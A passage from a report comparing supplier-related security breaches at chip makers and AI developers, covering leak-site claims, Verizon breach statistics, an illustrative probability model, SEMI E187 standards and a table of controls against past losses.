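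The files could also come from an earlier attack. Ingrasys belongs to Foxconn, which confirmed two attacks in 2026. The December attackers claimed too little data to account for INC's total, but Nitrogen claimed more than enough in May, including Nvidia documents. INC says its intrusion is unrelated to earlier incidents, but a group selling old files would say the same. Comparing INC's screenshots with Nitrogen's samples might settle the matter, but nobody has published a comparison.

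INC most likely has some genuine documents from one of Nvidia's partners, though the total it claims is unproven. If the documents did come from a partner, Nvidia's own systems may well be untouched.

#### How old they are

A range such as "2019 to 2026" doesn't show how recent most of the files are, because one recent file among thousands of old ones would make it true. Antipov counts Vera Rubin among Nvidia's future platforms, but Faisal calls it the current one. If Faisal is right, the plans are already much less valuable to a competitor.

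The data-centre plans could matter most to AI developers. Meta trains its own models, and Oracle runs machines for OpenAI, so a plan for an Oracle site might show where OpenAI's next chips will go, even if the thief took it from a server maker with no OpenAI contract. Nobody has said any of the screenshots shows where those chips will go.

### What the public cases leave out

A leak site mostly lists victims who have not paid. Check Point Research counted 412 victims on The Gentlemen's site in May 2026 and thought others had probably paid and so never appeared. The leaked material included a negotiation in which the group asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. A supplier that pays quickly and has no legal duty to report the theft may leave no public trace of it.

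Many thefts don't end in a demand for money, and some suppliers don't notice them, as the Dragos test showed. A government that steals chip designs or training methods wants to use them quietly, and it might lose its access if the theft became public. Public cases therefore overrepresent criminals who want attention, relative to the thieves that a chip company or AI developer may have most reason to fear.

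False claims distort the record in the other direction by inflating victim counts. Matthews reports 1,123 victims of The Gentlemen by November 2026, but that figure comes from the group's own claims. The Nvidia listing presumably adds one to such totals even if the group has no Nvidia files. Famous companies probably attract more false claims than obscure ones, because a claim about an unknown parts maker would make no headlines.

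### How this affects a comparison of the two industries

These gaps would roughly cancel out if they were the same in both industries, but they probably aren't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers to chip companies and suppliers to AI developers each suffer 100 thefts in a year. Extortion groups commit 60 of the thefts in the chip industry but only 20 in AI, where more of the thieves quietly use stolen keys or copy prompts. Half of the extorted suppliers pay and stay off the leak sites, so the public sees 30 chip cases and 10 AI cases. If the groups also invent 10 claims against each industry, the totals become 40 and 20, and chip suppliers appear to suffer twice as many thefts as AI suppliers even though both suffered 100.

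The cost figures have a similar bias. MKS's losses are known in detail because it is a listed company that reports to investors every quarter, and Applied Materials disclosed its expected loss for the same reason. Mercor is privately owned and published no such accounts after its breach. A table of known losses would therefore show large, precise figures for chips and no figures for AI, which readers could easily mistake for an absence of losses.

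If INC's files are genuine, the same theft exposed a chip company's server designs and an AI developer's building plans. Counting it only as a chip case would then understate AI developers' exposure.

Public cases are therefore poor evidence of which industry's suppliers are attacked more often or lose more, but they are better evidence of what can happen. Quanta confirmed an attack, and drawings that appeared afterwards matched a later product. That is enough to show that a thief can get a customer's designs from its manufacturer. One well-documented case can show the same for AI developers, even if no one knows how many others there were.

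## Adding up exposure and testing the controls

Verizon, the American telecoms company, collects records of breaches that never appear on leak sites. Almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers, send it anonymised cases each year. In its newest report, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 48 percent of breaches involved a third party.

### What the 48 percent counts

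The sample covers more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries, from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that an unauthorised person received data, so an outage alone doesn't count.

"Third party" breaches include three kinds of case, according to SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a security company's summary. Attackers may enter the customer's network through a flaw in software it bought, break into a vendor that holds the customer's data, or use a vendor's login to reach the customer. The Mixpanel theft was the second kind, and Uber's loss through Fireworks was the third. A company that forgot to update its firewall could belong to the first. Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, defended this broad definition when the previous edition came out, saying that a company's choice of vendor influences whether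 it is vulnerable, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

One breach can also combine several kinds, which happened increasingly often in 2025, according to Kiteworks' *60% Third-Party Breach Surge Demands Control Plane*. Mercor's breach probably combined several, if the poisoned LiteLLM library led to the theft of its files.

The third-party share was 15 percent two editions ago and 30 percent in the last one. Some of the latest rise may come from unpatched software, since the share of breaches that began with a software flaw also rose from 20 to 31 percent. Some may come from the sample, which grew from 12,195 breaches to more than 22,000 in a year. The ratings company SecurityScorecard found third parties in 35.5 percent of 1,000 breaches from 2024, according to TechRadar's *Third-party security issues could be the biggest threat facing your business* (2025). Verizon's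 figure for roughly the same period was in the same range, at 30 percent.

The share in manufacturing was 61 percent, but that category includes food and furniture as well as chips. AI developers have no category of their own.

None of these figures is the chance that a supplier will harm a company in a given year. Verizon studies companies that had a breach, so its sample can't show how many others had none.

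### An illustrative model

Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, has n suppliers, each with the same independent chance p of a breach in any year. The chance that one supplier avoids a breach that year is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 suppliers at 2 percent each, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 64 percent. Most of those breaches would hardly matter to Alder, because a caterer or a travel agency holds nothing that a competitor wants. If only 10 of the 50 hold sensitive copies, the chance of a breach at one or more of them is about 18 percent a year. Over five years it rises to 64 percent, because 10 suppliers over five years have as many chances to fail as 50 suppliers in one.

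Alder can reduce the 18 percent chance in two ways. If it cuts the number of suppliers with sensitive copies from ten to five, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. If it keeps all ten and each halves its own risk, the result is almost the same. Alder can decide who gets a copy, but it can only press its suppliers to improve their security.

### Shared suppliers

The formula assumes that breaches are independent, which is often false for AI developers. Mercor worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at once. The table compares three developers that use separate data vendors with three that share one. In both cases, each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year.

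| | Three separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular developer loses data | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one developer does | 14.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all three do | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Average number of developers hit per year | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All three developers would lose data in the same year about once in 8,000 years if they used separate vendors, and once in 20 years if they shared one. Each developer's own risk is 5 percent a year either way, so it has little reason of its own to avoid a vendor that its competitors use. Losing data at the same time does extra harm because a thief could compare three sets of grading rules and keep the best parts of each, and all three developers would be looking for a replacement vendor in the same week.

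Sharing a vendor has an advantage too, because there are fewer years with any loss. A large vendor may also be able to afford better security than three small ones, although it is a more attractive target.

The ratings company Black Kite tries to measure how far such breaches spread. Its *Third Party Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 5.28 victims per supplier breach in 2025. The average was 4.73 in 2022 and 2.56 in 2024, so it varies too much to establish a trend. It also depends on what counts as a victim. BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* reports that the 2025 average rests on 136 incidents and 719 named companies, and that an estimated 26,000 other affected companies have not been named. If that estimate is right, including them would raise the average to nearly 200.

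Suppliers can also fail together because they use the same software. Suppose half of each supplier's 2 percent chance of a breach comes from its own mistakes and half from a free library that all 50 have installed. Alder's chance of at least one breach then falls from 64 to about 40 percent, but in one year out of a hundred, a poisoned update hits all 50 suppliers together. That would almost never happen if breaches were independent. LiteLLM in March 2026 was a partial case of such a shared failure.

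The model treats each breach as equally bad, leaves out outages and fourth parties, and gives a caterer the same odds as a data vendor that extortion groups are pursuing. It also assumes that a breached supplier loses everything it holds, although many intruders reach only part of it. The 2 and 5 percent figures are invented. To measure the real odds, someone would have to follow a fixed group of suppliers for several years and count all their breaches, including undisclosed ones. The model is useful for comparing arrangements, such as ten holders of sensitive data against five, but not for forecasting.

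### What chip companies now require

The chip industry has done more than AI developers to set common rules for suppliers. Work on its best-known standard, SEMI E187, began in 2019, the year after the WannaCry infection at TSMC, according to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Advances Democratic Supply Chain Cybersecurity*. SEMI published it in January 2022. It applies to the machines in a chip factory and covers four things:

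- the operating system, which should be one that its maker still supports
- the security of the machine's network connections
- protection against malware on the machine itself
- logs and other monitoring

A companion standard, E188, followed a month later and deals more directly with what went wrong in 2018. Under E188, suppliers scan equipment for malware before shipping it, and scan the devices their technicians use for maintenance. According to SEMI, the standard also points suppliers to outside guidance on closing unneeded ways into a machine and on reporting flaws. Teradyne, which makes chip-testing machines, provides a certificate confirming that it ran an antivirus scan on every computer it ships with a tester, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring Your Semiconductor Test Equipment Is Protected From Rising Cybersecurity Threats*.

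The American standards agency NIST took a looser approach. Its *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Community Profile*, issued as a draft in February 2025, lists security outcomes that a chip company should aim for. The profile is voluntary, and each company decides which outcomes matter most for its own risks, so it is useful for planning but a weak basis for rejecting a supplier.

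#### TSMC's demands

TSMC made E187 part of its purchase contracts in 2023 and checks machines in the four areas before bringing them in. That September it began requiring a checklist for manufacturing equipment that can connect to the internet, according to SEMI.

TSMC also examines the suppliers themselves. Its sustainability report for 2025 describes ten control standards for critical suppliers, covering areas such as malware protection and computer management. An outside platform scores suppliers' security, and TSMC audits key suppliers and helps them fix the problems it finds. More than 90 percent of its key suppliers earned an A or better from the outside assessors. TSMC also warns suppliers about new threats, and in 2024 it ran a security workshop for close to 500 of them.

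#### How far the standards have spread

Manufacturing Dive describes E187 certification as a baseline expectation for suppliers to chip factories worldwide. That seems premature, because the article names only three companies that had qualified. Many more may meet the standard without a certificate, since buyers can do their own checks on a machine.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs and SEMI launched the formal certification programme only in December 2025, with several organisations attending as "potential" certifiers and laboratories. The ministry's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026), which dates from March 2026, requires a test by an accredited laboratory and then a separate review by a certification body. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* reported that Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry had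 become the first laboratory certified to run the tests.

#### Whether losses have fallen

No published evidence shows that companies using these standards lose less. TSMC reported no financial loss or disruption from a material security incident in 2025 or early 2026, but it did not credit E187 for this, and there is no similar company without the standard to compare it with.

Infections like the one in 2018 are also too rare for a few quiet years to prove much. Suppose TSMC would suffer one every ten years if it did nothing. It would have a 73 percent chance of getting through three years without one, so the quiet period since 2023 is only slightly more likely if the standard works than if it doesn't. The number of infected machines that suppliers or TSMC caught before connecting them would be better evidence. If the scans regularly find infections, they are probably preventing losses.

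Supplier checks cost TSMC so little that it doesn't need much proof they work. It spent more than NT$1 billion on information security in 2025, and supplier checks were only part of that. NT$1 billion is less than 0.03% of its NT$3,809 billion revenue. The 2018 infection cost it NT$2.596 billion. For a small equipment maker, the testing and paperwork could take up a much larger share of revenue.

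### What AI developers ask of their suppliers

AI developers have published no common standard like E187. Their public rules mostly concern their own defences, above all those around the weights.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models, encrypt those weights, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach them. They also agree to bring in independent security reviewers where needed. A cloud host has to help with much of this, since its buildings belong on the register.

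These rules largely don't cover data vendors, which don't need access to the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta, another Mercor customer, refused.

Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dealt more directly with suppliers in the version that applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the policy's stricter security standard, Anthropic planned to keep an inventory of the software it used, control how it bought hardware, and allow only trusted code into its systems. It also had to document how a model would meet the standard while running in a partner's environment. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

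OpenAI added requirements after the Mixpanel and Axios incidents, and its data agreement also covers its suppliers' own suppliers.

None of these documents contains a scored list of controls like TSMC's, though a developer's private contract with its data vendor may well contain one. Chip factories used to send each supplier their own security questionnaires, until an industry group combined them into one, Manufacturing Dive reports. AI developers could do the same, most obviously for a vendor that serves four of them. Those four could also share the cost of inspecting the vendor.

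### Five controls against ten losses

The next table applies five controls to losses from earlier in the report. The company in brackets is the one that would have used the control. "Prevented" means the loss would probably not have happened, and "reduced" means it would have been smaller. Where the company did use the control, as TSMC did with Kinmax's settings, the mark describes the control's actual effect.

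| Loss | Send less data | Narrow and expire keys | Check deliveries | Keep a second source | Rehearse cutting a supplier off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinmax, server settings (TSMC) | Reduced | Not touched | Reduced | Not touched | Not touched |
| Infected machine, 2018 (TSMC) | Not touched | Not touched | Prevented | Not touched | Not touched |
| MKS, late parts (Applied Materials) | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Reduced | Reduced |
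| MSI, signing keys (MSI's customers) | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
| Mixpanel, user records (OpenAI) | Reduced | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
| Mercor, training material (AI developers) | Reduced | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
| Fireworks, licence data (Uber) | Reduced | Reduced | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
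| Fireworks, agent records and what followed (Cursor) | Reduced | Reduced | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 (companies that installed it) | Not touched | Reduced | Prevented | Not touched | Reduced |
| Cloud outage, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Reduced | Reduced |
| Main cost | Staff time; less helpful suppliers | Jobs that fail when a key runs out | Delay, or many reviewers | Testing, spare capacity, another holder of secrets | Staff time; some lost service |

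These are judgments about what would have happened, and the Mercor row is the least certain because no customer has confirmed a loss of training material. The ten cases are only ones that became public, so the number of marks in a column doesn't show how often a control would help in general.

#### Sending less data

This control would have made half of the losses in the table smaller, but it would not have prevented any of them. TSMC could have had Kinmax leave TSMC's name off the installation files, since Kinmax believed the name had attracted the attackers. AI developers could have asked Mercor to delete finished work.

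A rough cost estimate helps in judging how much effort to spend on removing data from suppliers. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's 2026 study puts the average cost of a breach at about $6 million. In the illustrative model, ten suppliers with copies of sensitive data have one breach between them every five years. At $6 million each, those breaches would cost an average of $1.2 million a year. Removing the data from five of the suppliers would save about $600,000 a year, enough to pay a few people to sort files. But a leaked grading guide might cost its owner almost nothing, or far more than $6 million if it helps a competitor catch up.

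The control also lowers the quality of the questions. Birch's doctors write better questions about a drug if they know how Alder's model tends to get the answer wrong, but Alder would like to keep that kind of information to itself.

#### Narrowing and expiring keys

If a supplier's key has an expiry date, its access ends even if nobody notices a breach. The typical intrusion in Black Kite's 2025 data took 10 days to detect and 73 days to disclose, BriefGlance reports, so a 30-day key would usually have expired before the customer heard about the breach. Expiry wouldn't have protected Uber, because the attacker read the licence data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. But a key that opened only the current batch of records would have exposed fewer drivers.

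Customers should probably set these limits themselves, because suppliers are slow to secure their own accounts. Verizon found that only 23 percent of suppliers with weak protection on cloud accounts had completely fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

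In *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends requiring that second proof, removing inactive accounts and writing security duties into vendors' contracts. Removing inactive accounts disrupts the least work of the three, since nobody is using them.

#### Checking deliveries

Only this column has "prevented" marks, one for a scan at TSMC and one for a short wait before installing LiteLLM. Both controls come before the harm begins, while the others mostly limit what an attacker can do afterwards.

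Waiting three days also delays security fixes, but this would make little difference to most companies because they already patch slowly. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and fully fixed only 26 percent of them. The delay would matter more to a company that normally patches within hours.

Delivery checks do nothing when the supplier loses data that the customer sent out, as in the Mercor and Mixpanel rows.

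#### Keeping a second source

A second supplier protects against outages, but it can make theft more likely. If Alder gives the same grading rules to two data vendors, each with a 5 percent chance of a breach, the chance that at least one leaks the rules is 9.75 percent. Alder can avoid most of the added risk by giving each vendor different work, though then neither can immediately take over from the other.

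The same trade-off applies to model weights stored with cloud hosts. A developer that keeps a complete copy with a second host can switch quickly, but this exposes the weights to a second set of administrators. It could limit that exposure by encrypting the second copy and sending the key only when it needs to switch.

#### Rehearsing a cut-off

In a rehearsal, Alder would cancel all of Birch's logins for a day, see which work stops, and then try the old logins to make sure they fail. The last step is easy to skip, but if LiteLLM's staff had tried the leaked master key once, they would have learned that nobody had cancelled it.

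The "reduced" mark for Applied Materials assumes that the company would have acted on what it learned from a drill, for example by stocking more of the parts that only MKS could supply.

Some suppliers are too important to drop. An employee of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker, was involved in a leak of TSMC's newest, 2-nanometre technology. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that Tokyo Electron would stay on the supplier list. He called the leak an individual's mistake and the company "a very good supplier", according to Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman* (2026). A customer that keeps such a supplier can still practise suspending one person's access, or all remote access for a day, while deliveries continue.

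#### The losses at MSI

None of the five controls would have helped people who had already bought an MSI computer. These buyers had sent MSI nothing that mattered and held no key they could cancel, and their machines were genuine when they arrived. Only MSI could have prevented the loss, by keeping its signing keys out of its source code. A large buyer can ask about this before it orders, while it still has some influence.

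### Whether certificates measure anything

A common complaint is that suppliers' security questionnaires and certificates check only paperwork. A supplier can truthfully say it has a policy on access to customers' files while its staff share those files through public links, as Scale AI's staff did.

The E187 scheme gives the complaint some support. A certificate lasts three years, and the certification body has to check on the product only once in that time. Those who assess the test reports need a degree, a little over a year of security experience, six hours of security courses and one previous case. The certificate also covers a model rather than each machine, and a machine can pick up a virus after the laboratory has tested the design, so E188's scan before shipping matters more than E187 for preventing an accident like the one in 2018.

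Outside scores have a different weakness. If more than 90 percent of TSMC's key suppliers get an A, the grade barely distinguishes a careful supplier from an ordinary one. The high marks may reflect real improvement, since TSMC pushed for it for years, but suppliers also learn which problems the scoring service can detect from outside and fix those first. An outside scan would not show that a technician has more access than the job needs, or that a vendor keeps interview videos for years.

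Scans catch some failures that a questionnaire would miss. Black Kite looked at the 50 vendors that the world's 2,000 largest companies most often share and found that 70 percent of them had unpatched flaws that attackers were known to exploit. These vendors presumably answer security questionnaires all the time. Black Kite sells this kind of scan, though, and a visible flaw doesn't always give an attacker a way in.

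The paperwork still has some uses. A buyer can refuse delivery of a machine that fails a contractual standard, and a vendor that lied on a form is easier to sue. But TSMC told investors that there is "no assurance" that each of its service providers will meet the security obligations in its agreement.

A buyer can ask a supplier to demonstrate its controls, not just promise them. Alder could ask Birch to try logging in with a key that should have expired, or to list everyone who opened the grading guide last week. Alder could also use the method Dragos used on inference providers and hide in the guide a working key to an empty account. If someone uses the key, Alder will know that the guide has reached the wrong person, perhaps before Birch does.
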